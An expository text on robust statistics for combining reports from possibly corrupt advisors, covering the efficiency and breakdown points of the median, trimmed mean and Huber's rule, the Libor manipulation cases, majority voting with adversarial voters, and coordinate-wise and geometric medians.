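The median keeps its bias small but loses precision because it uses only the order of the reports, not the distances between them. Statisticians measure this loss by a rule's efficiency, which is the variance of the mean divided by the variance of the rule when every report is honest and the errors are normal.

The variance of the mean is σ²/n. For rules like the median and Huber's compromise, let ψ(z) be the pull on the answer of a report z standard deviations away. *Optimally Bounding the GES (Hampel's Problem)*, a set of 2015 lecture notes from the University of British Columbia, gives the variance on a large panel as

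(σ²/n) · E[ψ(Z)²] / (E[Z · ψ(Z)])²,

where Z is a standard normal variable and E is the average over its distribution. For the median, ψ is +1 for every report above the answer and −1 for every report below it. The numerator is then 1, and the denominator is the square of the average of |Z|, which is 2/π. The median's variance is therefore π/2, or 1.57, times that of the mean. Its efficiency is 2/π, about 64%, and it needs 57% more advisors for the same precision. The loss is slightly smaller on small panels. Eleven honest advisors combined by the median are about as precise as seven combined by the mean.

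The comparison reverses when large honest errors are more common than under the normal distribution. Under the Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, the median has half the variance of the mean, so the mean needs twice as many advisors to be as precise. Under the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are heavier still, the mean of a thousand reports is as widely scattered as a single report.

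Much smaller departures still matter. The textbook section *Robust estimators* gives an example with honest errors, 1% of which come from a distribution five times as wide. That 1% raises the variance of the mean by 24%. The median becomes more precise than the mean when the share of wide errors reaches about 2.7%. At 5%, the variance is 1.7σ²/n for the median and 2.2σ²/n for the mean. The statistician John Tukey made this point in 1960. According to *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics* (Huber, 2002), he was apparently the first to recognize how sensitive standard methods are to departures that look negligible.

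### Choosing how much to trim

The trimmed mean lies between the mean and the median in both respects. Let α = k/n be the fraction of reports that the rule drops at each end. If ε is no larger than α, trimming removes all the false reports at the top. But it removes more honest reports at the bottom than at the top, so the remaining window is off-center. With φ for the height of the standard normal curve, the maximum bias for normal errors is

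b = σ · (1 − ε)/(1 − 2α) · [φ(z₁) − φ(z₂)],

where z₁ = Φ⁻¹(α/(1 − ε)) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹((1 − α)/(1 − ε)) mark the edges of the window among the honest reports. If ε is larger than α, the rule breaks down and the bias has no limit. The table uses Huber's contamination model and, for his compromise rule, assumes that the collector knows σ.

| Rule | Bias at 10% corrupt | At 20% | At 30% | At 40% | Extra advisors needed if all are honest |
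|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trim 10% at each end | 0.21σ | no limit | no limit | no limit | 6% |
| Trim 20% | 0.16σ | 0.42σ | no limit | no limit | 14% |
| Trim 30% | 0.15σ | 0.35σ | 0.69σ | no limit | 25% |
| Trim 40% | 0.14σ | 0.32σ | 0.58σ | 1.09σ | 39% |
| Median | 0.14σ | 0.32σ | 0.57σ | 0.97σ | 57% |
| Huber's compromise, 1.345σ | 0.18σ | 0.42σ | 0.74σ | 1.25σ | 5% |

Trimming exactly as much as the expected corruption leaves no margin. The bias of 0.21σ for 10% trimming holds only if at most 10% of advisors are corrupt. If each of 100 advisors is corrupt independently with probability 10%, more than ten are corrupt in about two panels out of five, and the bias in those panels has no limit. Trimming 20% protects against this and also lowers the bias to 0.16σ, but it requires about 8% more advisors.

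The gains from trimming diminish as more is trimmed. If 10% of the panel is corrupt, switching from 30% trimming to the median lowers the maximum bias by less than 0.01σ but requires about a quarter more advisors for the same precision. The median is mainly worth using when the corrupt fraction may approach one half.

Huber's compromise has a breakdown point of one half and needs only 5% more advisors when all are honest. The British Columbia notes prove that rules of this type are the most efficient in their class for any chosen limit on gross-error sensitivity. In practice the collector has to estimate σ from the same reports, so a corrupt advisor who can distort that estimate can distort the answer.

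The distance at which the penalty changes should also depend on the size of the panel. A distance close to zero gives the median, and a very large one gives the mean. With 10% corruption, Fraiman and colleagues found that the best distance for a 95% interval falls from about 0.79σ for 20 reports to 0.34σ for 500. The best rule for a small panel is closer to the mean because random error is the larger problem there. For experts who give probabilities on yes-or-no questions, the best amount of trimming depends on other things, such as how much information the experts share.

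### When honest errors are skewed

The bias figures so far all assume that honest errors are symmetric around the truth. *Robust estimators* states that the trimmed mean has no bias for symmetric distributions. For skewed distributions, the mean, the trimmed mean and the median converge to different values even when no advisor is corrupt.

Suppose many honest advisors estimate the cost of a project, and their estimates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 100. Most estimates are below the mean, and a few are far above it. On a large panel the mean approaches 100, the 10% trimmed mean approaches 83, the 25% trimmed mean approaches 74 and the median approaches 69. The standard deviation is also 100, so the gap between the mean and the median is about 0.31σ, nearly as large as the error that 20% corruption could cause with normal errors.

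The right answer depends on how the advisors err and on the collector's purpose. If the advisors' errors average zero, the true cost is 100 and the median is far too low. If each advisor is as likely to guess too high as too low, the true cost is 69 and the mean is too high. Someone budgeting for hundreds of different projects needs the average cost, because multiplying the median cost by the number of projects would leave the budget short.

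### Libor

Libor, the interest-rate benchmark whose trimming rule came up earlier, shows how much a small, bounded error can be worth. Every working day, each bank on a panel stated the rate at which it could borrow from other banks. The *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Sections 6(c) and 6(d)* (2012), a settlement between the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Barclays, describes a calculation that dropped the top and bottom quarters of the submissions and averaged the remaining eight. The panel therefore had sixteen banks, with k = 4 and a breakdown point of 5/16. The dollar panel later grew to eighteen banks.

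Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam (2012), in *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?*, describe a common misconception that a single bank could not affect the rate, because trimming would discard an extreme submission. But a bank that moves its quote from the bottom of the list to the top shifts the whole window. The lowest quote in the window drops out, and the lowest of the discarded high quotes enters. Numbering the quotes from lowest to highest as x₁, …, xₙ, the rate rises by

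(xₙ₋ₖ₊₁ − xₖ₊₁) / (n − 2k).

Their example is the Australian-dollar panel on June 29, 2012, when seven banks submitted quotes and the rule dropped one at each end. If the lowest bank had submitted the highest bank's figure, a quote of 4.03% would have replaced one of 3.99% in the average of the remaining five, raising the rate by 0.8 basis points (0.008 percentage points). For a panel of eleven, Libor's rules dropped three quotes at each end. Under that rule, a corrupt lowest advisor would raise the answer on the reports from 95 to 105 by (103 − 98)/5 = 1.

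Eisl and colleagues repeated this calculation for every day from January 2005 to June 2012, apart from a few with faulty data. They set the lowest one, two or three submissions equal to the highest of that day and recomputed the rate. They measured how far banks could have moved the rate, since the submissions alone are not enough to identify the false ones. They also examined Euribor, a similar benchmark for the euro that dropped the highest and lowest 15% of submissions.

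| Average shift in basis points | Australian-dollar Libor, 7–8 banks | US-dollar Libor, 16–18 banks | Euribor, 37 or more banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bank, trimmed mean | 1.13 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Three banks, trimmed mean | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.54 |
| Three banks, median | more than 3.47 | 1.14 | 0.27 |

These shifts are tiny, but the contracts tied to the rates were enormous. Eisl and colleagues report that Deutsche Bank calculated in September 2008 that a one-basis-point change in Libor or Euribor could earn or cost it €68 million. At that rate, 0.45 basis points would be worth about €31 million.

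The effect also grew with disagreement among the banks, as expected when the maximum bias is proportional to σ. Three banks could move the dollar rate by an average of 0.16 basis points before July 2007 and 2.15 basis points afterwards, when the financial crisis had driven the submissions apart.

On the Australian-dollar panel, three colluding banks moved the median most and the untrimmed mean least, the opposite of the usual ranking. The eleven advisors produce the same reversal if false reports cannot exceed 105. If the advisors who would have reported 95, 96 and 97 all report 105 instead, the mean rises by 2.45, the trimmed mean with k = 2 by 2.86 and the median by 3. Three banks out of seven or eight were enough to break the Australian trimmed mean, and the shift stayed small only because the study capped each false quote at the day's highest. Robust rules protect against extreme reports,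 but they help little when corrupt advisors make up a large share of the panel and keep their reports within the honest range.

In its order against Barclays, the CFTC found that the bank had made false reports and tried to manipulate Libor and Euribor. From at least mid-2005 to the fall of 2007, and occasionally into 2009, the bank's derivatives traders asked its submitters for higher or lower figures to benefit their own positions, and the submitters routinely complied. Some traders also coordinated Euribor submissions with traders at other banks. During the crisis, managers told the submitters to lower the bank's Libor figures so that it would not look short of money. Barclays settled without admitting or denying the findings, except to the extent that it admitted them in related cases. The order does not calculate how far the bank's conduct moved the published rates.

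Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) found similar conduct at other banks. In its *Final Notice* to UBS, it found that traders colluded with brokers to influence yen submissions, and that one of those traders colluded directly with other banks on the panel. It also found that the Royal Bank of Scotland had tried to influence other banks' yen submissions. The CFTC found that the yen submitters at Lloyds TSB and Rabobank had colluded as well. A collector who assumed a single corrupt advisor would therefore have underestimated the number.

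Proving that a particular submission was false was difficult. Eisl and colleagues note that banks moved up and down the ranking from day to day, which made it virtually impossible to identify manipulation from the submissions alone. A related problem was central to a criminal case against two traders, Tom Hayes and Carlo Palombo. In *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025), the UK Supreme Court held that a submission was a matter of opinion, usually a choice from a range of rates that could each be a true answer.

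The trial judge had told Hayes's jury that any submission influenced by trading advantage was automatically not genuine. The UK Supreme Court ruled that this was a question of fact for the jury and quashed Hayes's and Palombo's convictions, though it said there was ample evidence on which a properly directed jury could have convicted Hayes. An advisor who picks the most profitable number from an honest range is biased but never an outlier, so trimming cannot single out that report. Libor was no longer in use by 2024, according to LexisNexis' legal summary *UK Supreme Court quashes Hayes and Palombo LIBOR/Euribor convictions for jury misdirection* (2025).

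### Is one half worth aiming for?

Statisticians disagree about how much a high breakdown point should matter when choosing a rule. Those who give it more weight point out that the collector seldom knows in advance what fraction of advisors is corrupt, so a rule that withstands nearly one half is safe for the widest range of possible fractions.

High-breakdown rules also help with masking, in which several false reports make one another harder to detect. A common way to clean data is to discard every report more than three standard deviations from the mean. If two of the eleven advisors report 1,000,000, the mean rises to about 182,000 and the standard deviation to about 386,000. Each false report is then only 2.1 standard deviations from the mean, so the collector discards nothing. The median of the same reports is 102 and their median absolute deviation is 3, which makes the two false reports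 obvious. The collector can therefore use a high-breakdown rule to find and discard false reports, then average the rest. *Robust estimators* recommends robust estimates for this purpose because ordinary estimates can hide outliers.

In his 2002 essay on Tukey, Huber writes that his 1983 paper with Donoho, together with Tukey's emphasis on heavy-tailed errors, led some people to attach exaggerated importance to high-breakdown methods in regression, which predicts one quantity from several others. He calls uncritical insistence on a breakdown point close to 50% "just as foolish" as uncritical use of a method whose breakdown point is below 5%.

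Rules with the same breakdown point can differ greatly in other respects. Huber gives the example of Tukey's "shorth", the average of the reports in the shortest interval that contains half of them. Its random error shrinks with the cube root of the number of reports, while the error of most rules shrinks with the square root. Halving the shorth's error takes eight times as many advisors instead of four. Huber traces least median of squares, a well-known high-breakdown method for regression, back to the shorth.

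The shorth can also have a larger bias than the median. With eleven advisors, it averages the six reports closest to one another and withstands five corrupt advisors, as the median does. If the five lowest advisors are corrupt and report 1,000,000, the shorth gives 102.5, which is better than the median's 105. But if they all report 109.9, the six closest reports are their five and the honest 105, so the shorth gives about 109.1, while the median is still 105.

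For a single quantity, a collector with a reliable estimate of σ can avoid much of this dispute by using Huber's compromise rule, which loses little efficiency and only some protection when a large fraction of advisors is corrupt. On small panels, Huber's lower limit of 5% excludes little besides the mean and other rules that depend on the lowest or highest report. One corrupt advisor out of eleven is 9%, and dropping one report at each end raises the breakdown point to 2/11, or 18%.

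Tukey cared more about whether people used a robust method than about which one they chose. Huber reports that Tukey thought efficiencies between 90% and 100% were nearly the same to a user. He also thought it was fine to compute both the ordinary and the robust answer routinely, and to think hard only when they differed enough to matter. For the eleven advisors, comparing the mean with the median would expose the false report of 1,195. It would miss a corrupt advisor who reports 105 instead of 95, because the mean is then 100.9 and the median 101.

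## Votes, scores and probabilities

A yes-or-no vote, a score from 0 to 5 and a probability all have a highest and a lowest possible value, so no number of corrupt advisors can push the combined answer beyond those limits. Davies and Gather therefore define the breakdown point only where two answers can lie arbitrarily far apart. Under their definition, even the mean would never break down on a bounded scale.

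### Measuring breakdown on a bounded scale

Suppose the eleven advisors whose honest reports run from 95 to 105 must choose numbers between 0 and 200. Tyler and Oja proposed repairing the definition by calling a rule broken once corrupt advisors can drive its answer to the end of the scale. The median reaches 200 when six advisors report 200. The trimmed mean with k = 2 needs nine, because the seven reports it averages and the two it drops above them must all be 200. The mean needs all eleven. Genton and Lucas proposed that a rule breaks when its answer stops depending on the honest reports, which gives the same three counts here.

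These counts rank the rules in the opposite order from the usual breakdown point. The mean ranks best because even one honest report moves it a little. But a single corrupt advisor can shift it by 9.5, almost the full width of the honest range.

A more useful question is how many corrupt advisors it takes to cause an error of a given size. Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*, use a breakdown function ε*(δ), the smallest corrupt fraction that can move the answer by at least δ. Setting δ to infinity gives the ordinary breakdown point. They study rankings, where no two answers can be further apart than an order and its reverse, and they argue that a collector in this situation generally needs the whole function. The function for the eleven advisors on the scale from 0 to 200 is shown below.

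| Shift in the answer | Corrupt advisors needed: mean | Trimmed mean, k = 2 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| at least 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| at least 10 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| at least 20 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| at least 50 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| at least 75 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| 100 (the end of the scale) | 11 | 9 | 6 |

The median is the hardest of the three to move by 5, 10 or 20, but a sixth corrupt advisor can move it to the end of the scale. The mean moves gradually as the number of corrupt advisors grows. The median is the safer choice unless errors of up to about 50, a quarter of the scale, are harmless.

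The breakdown function is the inverse of the maximum bias from the previous section. On a large panel with normal errors, corrupters who choose which 20% of the reports to replace can move the median by 0.52σ, so ε*(0.52σ) is 20%.

### Flipping a decision

A vote has only two possible answers, so the only error is the wrong decision. Suppose the collector asks the eleven advisors whether the quantity is at least 98. If all answer honestly, eight say yes and three say no, so three corrupt advisors can reverse the result by switching to no. If the question is whether the quantity is at least 100, the honest vote is six to five and one corrupt advisor is enough. If it is whether the quantity is at least 95, all eleven say yes and it takes six. The fraction of corrupt advisors needed to reverse the vote is therefore 1/11, 3/11 or 6/11, depending on the question.

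An election's margin of victory is the number of votes that must be altered to change the winner. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the paper's own breakdown function for rankings, which is the number of altered votes needed to move the whole order by a given distance. The margin is easy to find in a yes-or-no vote, but for some ways of combining rankings the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large election.

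The collector sees only the final tally, which includes any corrupt votes. Each corrupt vote can change the gap between yes and no by two, so if the gap in the tally is larger than 2f, f corrupt advisors did not change the outcome. With two possibly corrupt advisors out of eleven, an 8–3 vote meets this condition but a 7–4 vote does not.

The collector can declare a narrower vote undecided. Goibert and colleagues recommend something similar for rankings. They found that corrupting less than 5% of one distribution over four items could reverse more than half of the pairwise comparisons in the Kemeny median, the order that disagrees least with the submitted rankings. Pairs of nearly equal items are the easiest to swap, so their method treats such items as tied.

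### How many corrupt voters a majority can withstand

Honest advisors also make mistakes, and corrupt ones can add to them. Suppose each honest advisor is right with probability q, independently of the others, and the pool is very large. If nobody is corrupt, the majority is almost certainly right whenever q is above one half. This is the large-group part of Condorcet's jury theorem, which *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) derives from the law of large numbers. *More, better or different?* (2024) states versions of the theorem for voters of unequal competence, in terms of their average probability of being right.

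A corrupt advisor who knows the truth and always votes against it has a competence of zero. With a corrupt fraction ε, the average competence is (1 − ε)q, and the majority is right in the long run only if

(1 − ε)q > 1/2, which gives ε < 1 − 1/(2q).

| Accuracy of honest advisors, q | 100% | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt fraction at which the majority fails | 50% | 44% | 37.5% | 29% | 17% | 9% |

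The limit of one half holds only if the honest advisors are always right. On hard questions, where honest advisors do little better than chance, a small corrupt minority is enough to make the majority vote wrong.

No other way of counting the votes does better. Suppose there are 600 advisors, 100 of them corrupt, and q = 0.6. If the truth is yes, 300 of the 500 honest advisors vote yes and 200 vote no, and the corrupt ones make it 300–300 by voting no. If the truth is no, 200 honest advisors vote yes and 300 vote no, and the corrupt ones make it 300–300 by voting yes. The collector sees the same tally either way, much as in the proof of the one-half limit. If more than 100 are corrupt, they can keep the tally even by having some of them vote correctly.

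Corrupt advisors do less damage when they don't know the truth. *Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2014) considers sensors that each send a yes or a no, where a corrupt sensor can only alter its own noisy reading. The most harmful choice is to reverse every reading. A sensor that reverses a reading of 60% accuracy is still right 40% of the time, and the collector loses all information only when half the sensors are corrupt. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) uses the usual name, critical power, for the corrupt fraction that makes the decision no better than a coin flip. When readings are 60% accurate, the critical power falls from 50% to 17% if the corrupt sensors know the truth.

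On a small panel, the majority's accuracy falls gradually as the number of corrupt advisors rises. If eleven honest advisors are each right independently with probability q = 0.7, their majority is right 92% of the time. If three of the eleven are corrupt and always vote wrongly, this falls to 55%, and with four it falls to 33%.

A majority's reliability also depends on its size. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers fourteen independent advisers, each right with probability q = 0.7. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8–6. If four of the fourteen are corrupt and always vote wrongly, an 8–6 majority is right only about 54% of the time.

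With more than two options, honest mistakes may spread over several wrong answers, which lets the vote withstand more corrupt advisors. Let ε be the share of all advisors who are corrupt, q the share of honest advisors who choose the right answer, and w the share of honest advisors who choose the most popular wrong answer. If all the corrupt advisors back that wrong answer, the right answer still gets the most votes as long as ε < (q − w)/(1 + q − w). With q = 0.7 and the mistakes split evenly among three wrong answers, w is 0.1 and the limit is 37.5%. If all the mistakes fall on one wrong answer, the limit is 29%, the same as for a yes-or-no vote.

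### When honest advisors make the same mistakes

The jury theorem assumes that honest advisors make mistakes independently. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2025) drops this assumption. In its model, each honest expert receives a private yes-or-no signal and reports it. All honest experts have the same chance *a* of a yes signal when the truth is yes, and *b* when the truth is no, but their signals can be correlated in any way. The *k* corrupt experts know the truth and every honest report, and they work together.

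The collector combines the reports into a number y between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the truth is yes. Under absolute loss, the penalty is the distance from y to the truth, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Guo and Kong judge a rule by its regret, its expected loss minus that of an ideal collector who sees only the honest reports and knows how the signals are related. They look for the rule with the smallest worst-case regret. Worst-case loss alone would not separate good rules from bad ones, because every rule does badly if the honest experts know nothing.

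Their answer for absolute loss is the trimmed mean. With yes-or-no reports, it removes k yes votes and k no votes and returns the share of yes votes among the rest. It returns 0 if there are k or fewer yes votes, and 1 if there are k or fewer no votes.

The proof constructs an especially bad case. Suppose there are eleven advisors, two of them corrupt, and yes and no are equally likely to be true. If the truth is yes, all nine honest advisors say yes with probability 74%, and otherwise only two do. If the truth is no, none of the nine says yes with probability 74%, and otherwise seven do. Each honest advisor is therefore right 80% of the time. The two corrupt advisors always vote for the wrong answer.

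The collector then always sees a 9–2 vote, and the majority is right 74% of the time, so no rule can have an expected loss below 0.26. The ideal collector is never wrong, because nine or two honest yes votes mean the answer is yes, while seven or none mean it is no. Any rule therefore has a regret of at least 0.26, and the trimmed mean has a regret of exactly 0.26.

The trimmed mean does no worse in any other case because it rises linearly between two and nine yes votes. Within that range, the expected loss depends only on the average number of yes votes, which the honest advisors' accuracy fixes however their mistakes are related. A majority vote jumps from 0 to 1 between five and six yes votes. If the truth is yes, the worst correlation has exactly five honest advisors voting yes as often as possible, which is 45% of the time, and the majority is wrong each time.

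| Votes dropped on each side | 0 (mean) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (majority) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret with two corrupt advisors | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.45 |

Dropping too many votes raises regret about as much as dropping too few. Guo and Kong state that regret grows roughly in proportion to the error in the collector's guess of k. The formula in their lemma appears to have a sign reversed, since it gives the plain mean a negative regret on this panel, so the table uses worst-case values computed directly.

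If yes and no are equally likely and honest advisors are right with probability q in both cases, their regret formula becomes

regret = (1 − γ)(1 − q)/(1 − 2γ),

where γ = k/n is the corrupt fraction. At q = 0.9 the regret is 0.10 with nobody corrupt, 0.13 at 20%, 0.30 at 40% and 0.50 at 44%, where the collector might as well flip a coin. The trimmed mean is optimal only up to that point, and the general condition on γ reduces to γ ≤ 1 − 1/(2q), the same limit as for independent voters. Beyond it the best rule is a constant answer. An uneven prior lowers the limit further. At q = 0.8, it falls from 37.5% to 25% if yes is true only 30% of the time.

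Independent and correlated mistakes lead to the same limit, but below it, adding advisors helps only when their mistakes are independent. The majority then becomes almost certainly right as the panel grows. When mistakes are correlated, the regret depends only on the corrupt fraction.

### Squared loss and a test on image classifiers

Squared loss, (y − truth)², penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, so the best rule's answer no longer reaches 0 or 1, though it still rises in a straight line between k and n − k yes votes. For the eleven advisors above, it runs from 0.26 to 0.74, the worst-case probabilities that the truth is yes after 2 and 9 yes votes.

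To set these end points, the collector must know the prior probability of yes and the accuracies a and b, whereas under absolute loss it only needed to know k. Guo and Kong prove that if all three are unknown, the collector can do no better than always answering one half, even when every advisor is honest.

The best rule has an exact solution when at least one advisor is corrupt, because there is then a worst case in which the ideal collector is never wrong. When no advisor is corrupt, Guo and Kong need an algorithm to approximate it.

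For squared loss, they give a looser condition on the corrupt fraction γ. When the answers are equally likely, the condition is γ ≤ q/(1 + q), or 37.5% at q = 0.6. This seems too loose, because their proof assumes that the probability of yes never falls as more advisors vote yes, but under their rule it would fall once γ exceeds 1 − 1/(2q).

The experiments tested the rules on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each of 100 image classifiers was trained on 20,000 images chosen at random from 50,000, then judged whether a picture belonged to one class, such as cats. The experiments then added corrupt classifiers that either always contradicted the honest majority or answered at random.

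Under squared loss, their rule had the lowest regret against the contradicting classifiers, with the majority vote close behind. Plain averaging did well when few classifiers were corrupt but badly when many were, and it beat their rule when the corrupt classifiers were few and random. When the rules had to answer yes or no, the majority vote and a randomized version of the trimmed mean were both right about 96% of the time, compared with 98% for a single model trained on all the images.

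The majority vote did much better here than in the worst case, probably because the classifiers were accurate and did not all fail on the same pictures. The paper gives their average accuracy as about 85% in one place and about 90% in another. If the test pictures were spread evenly over the ten classes, always answering no would be right 90% of the time, which makes 96% less impressive.

For questions with m possible answers, Guo and Kong extend the randomized rule by removing k votes from each answer and then following one of the remaining votes at random. If ten advisors choose the first answer, five the second and two the third, and k is 3, the rule picks the first with probability 7/9 and the second with probability 2/9. The rule is optimal only if, among other conditions, the fraction of corrupt advisors is below 1/m.

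### When advisors report probabilities

Advisors who state a probability tell the collector more than advisors who vote, but a corrupt advisor can exploit the extra freedom. One danger arises when the collector averages log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), because log-odds are unbounded even though p lies between 0 and 1. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) uses log-odds in its rule for honest forecasters and proves that the rule's regret is at most 0.0255.

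An average of log-odds has the same weakness as the ordinary mean. If ten advisors report 90% and the eleventh reports a chance of one in 3.5 billion, the average corresponds to 50%. If the eleventh reports exactly zero, the result is 0%. The plain average of the probabilities is about 82% in both cases. Raising every report below 1% to 1% before averaging the log-odds gives about 83%.

Guo and Kong also found a problem that no rule can fix. Suppose one honest advisor knows the answer and reports 100% or 0%, while nine other honest advisors know nothing and report 50%. One corrupt advisor reports the opposite extreme. The collector then sees one 100%, one 0% and nine 50%s, whatever the truth is. The best answer is 50%, and under squared loss the regret is 1/4, the same as if the collector had asked no one. With m possible answers, m − 1 corrupt advisors can do the same, however many honest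 ones there are.

The regret can be almost as large with no corrupt advisors, so this result is less alarming than it looks. *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics* (2026) shows that the plain average of honest experts' probabilities is optimal in its setting and still has a worst-case regret of (n − 1)/(4n), or 0.23 for eleven experts. In the worst case, every expert usually reports 50% although their combined evidence settles the question. A real collector sees only the reports and can't use that evidence as the ideal collector can.

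Guo and Kong bound the damage from corrupt advisors using S, the largest change in the ideal collector's answer that k changed reports can cause. They prove that the regret under squared loss is at most S², and at least αS²/4 if every possible set of honest reports occurs with probability at least α. A corrupt advisor can always pose as an important honest one with the opposite view, so a panel that depends on one specialist is easy to mislead. In the yes-or-no model every honest expert is equally accurate, and a panel with q = 0.9 can withstand almost 44% corruption.

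## Reports with many components

Advisors often report several numbers at once. The AI judges that Acharya and colleagues studied score a text on up to five qualities, and a machine helping to train a large model may send millions of numbers. Let d be the number of components in each report. The error of an answer is its straight-line distance from the truth, which is the square root of the sum of the squared errors in the components.

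The ceiling of one half still applies when each report is a list of numbers. The proof only involves shifting reports, and Davies and Gather show that it works the same way for lists of any length. The median can be extended to lists in several ways, which differ in how many corrupt advisors they withstand and in how fast their errors grow with the number of components, d.

### The median of each component

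The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each component separately. Each of these medians withstands any minority of false values, so the rule has the same breakdown point as the median of single numbers, 6/11 for eleven advisors. With fewer corrupt advisors than that, every component of the answer lies between the lowest and highest honest values for that component.

The coordinate-wise median can also withstand false values scattered over many reports. In *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) consider attackers who change individual numbers on their way to the collector, so no advisor has to be wholly corrupt. They prove that the median still works if fewer than half of the values in each component are false. With eleven advisors and three components, up to five values per component, or fifteen in all, may be false. That is enough to put a false value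 in every report, so any rule that returns one of the reports would fail.

Taking the median of each component separately can give an answer that no weighted average of the reports could produce. Suppose three honest advisors each divide a budget among three departments, and each gives everything to a different one. Their reports are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median of each component is 0, so no department gets anything. The components of any weighted average of these reports add up to 1, and rescaling the medians can't make them do so because they are all 0. The same thing happens with eleven advisors who split four, four and three.

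Small errors in the components also add up. Under Huber's model, with normal errors and 10% corruption, corrupt advisors can shift the median of a single number by 0.14σ. If they report high values in every component, they shift every component by that much, and the total error is

√(0.14² + 0.14² + … + 0.14²) · σ = 0.14σ√d.

This is 1.4σ for 100 components and 140σ for a million.

Corrupt reports can look ordinary. An honest report with d components and independent errors of size σ in each is typically σ√d from the truth, or 10σ for 100 components. A corrupt report that is σ too high in every component is also 10σ from the truth, and none of its 100 numbers is unusual on its own. A collector who discards distant reports would therefore keep it.

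### The geometric median

The geometric median is the point t with the smallest total distance to all the reports, ‖x₁ − t‖ + … + ‖xₙ − t‖. For single numbers, it is the ordinary median. If the answer does not coincide with a report, the derivative of the total distance is zero there, which gives

Σ (xᵢ − t)/‖xᵢ − t‖ = 0.

Each term is an arrow of length 1 that points from the answer toward one report. Every report therefore pulls on the answer with the same strength, however far away it is, and at the answer the pulls cancel. Solving for the t in the numerator gives

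t = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1/‖xᵢ − t‖.

The geometric median is a weighted average of the reports, with smaller weights for more distant ones. As Minsker (2015) notes in *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces*, it therefore always lies within the span of the reports. For the three budgets, it gives each department a third.

The weights depend on the answer, so the collector has to find both together. The usual method, which Weiszfeld published in 1937, starts from the mean, computes the weights from it, takes the weighted average, and repeats from that average. Suppose ten honest advisors report the whole numbers from 96 to 105 and the eleventh falsely reports 1,195, so the mean is 200. The false report then gets about 1% of the total weight and each honest report about 10%, and the weighted average is 111.4. The next step gives 102.3, and further steps approach the median,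 101. With more components, only the formula for the distance changes. Each step takes about as much work as computing a mean, and Xie and colleagues cite a method whose total running time is nearly proportional to nd.

The geometric median has the highest breakdown point that a translation-equivariant rule can have, ⌈n/2⌉/n. But it is a weighted average of all the reports, including the corrupt ones, so it can fall outside the span of the honest reports. Suppose three honest advisors report (−1, 0), three report (1, 0), and five corrupt ones report (0, 1,000). The geometric median is about (0, 1.5), although every honest advisor gave 0 for the second component. The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0).

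The geometric median also depends on the units of measurement. The reports (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) have geometric median (0, 0.58). If the collector changes the first component from centimeters to millimeters, the reports become (−10, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 1), and the geometric median becomes (0, 1). Its second component has changed from 0.58 to 1, though the second component of each report is the same as before. Acharya and colleagues prove that the geometric median is equivariant under rotations and shifts, but they call it affine equivariant, which would also cover changes of units like this one.

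### How far off the geometric median can be

Minsker proves a bound that holds whatever the corrupt advisors report. If at least a share 1 − α of the reports lies within a distance r of the truth, with α below one half, the geometric median lies within

r · (1 − α)/√(1 − 2α)

of the truth. The proof compares the pulls on the answer. Suppose the answer is at a distance Δ from the truth, with Δ greater than r. Seen from the answer, the ball of radius r around the truth fills a cone, and every report in the ball pulls in a direction within that cone. Each of these reports therefore pulls toward the truth with a strength of at least √(1 − r²/Δ²). The other reports, a share of at most α, can at worst pull directly away from the truth with strength 1. The pulls balance only if

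(1 − α) · √(1 − r²/Δ²) ≤ α,

and solving for Δ gives the bound.

| Share α outside the ball | 20% | 30% | 40% | 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error, as a multiple of r | 1.03 | 1.11 | 1.34 | 3.6 |

For eleven advisors, the factor is 1.03 with two corrupt, 1.22 with four and 1.81 with five, so corruption does little harm relative to r until nearly half the advisors are corrupt.

The lemma's guarantee weakens as d grows, because honest reports are typically σ√d from the truth and a ball that contains most of them needs a radius r of about that size. With 100 components and 20% corruption, the lemma only bounds the error at a little over 10σ, and adding advisors doesn't improve this bound.

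The lemma allows for any arrangement of honest reports in the ball. If their errors are normal and independent, they surround the truth on all sides, and the error is smaller. On a large panel with many components, an answer at distance b from the truth feels an average pull of b/√(b² + dσ²) from each honest report, back toward the truth. The corrupt advisors do the most damage when they all report a remote point in the same direction. Setting (1 − ε)b/√(b² + dσ²) equal to ε gives

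b = εσ√d / √(1 − 2ε).

With 20% corruption and 100 components, the geometric median's error is 2.6σ, compared with 3.2σ for the coordinate-wise median. Both errors grow in proportion to √d, where d is the number of components. Acharya and colleagues found the same growth for the geometric median in simulations with 1,000 judges.

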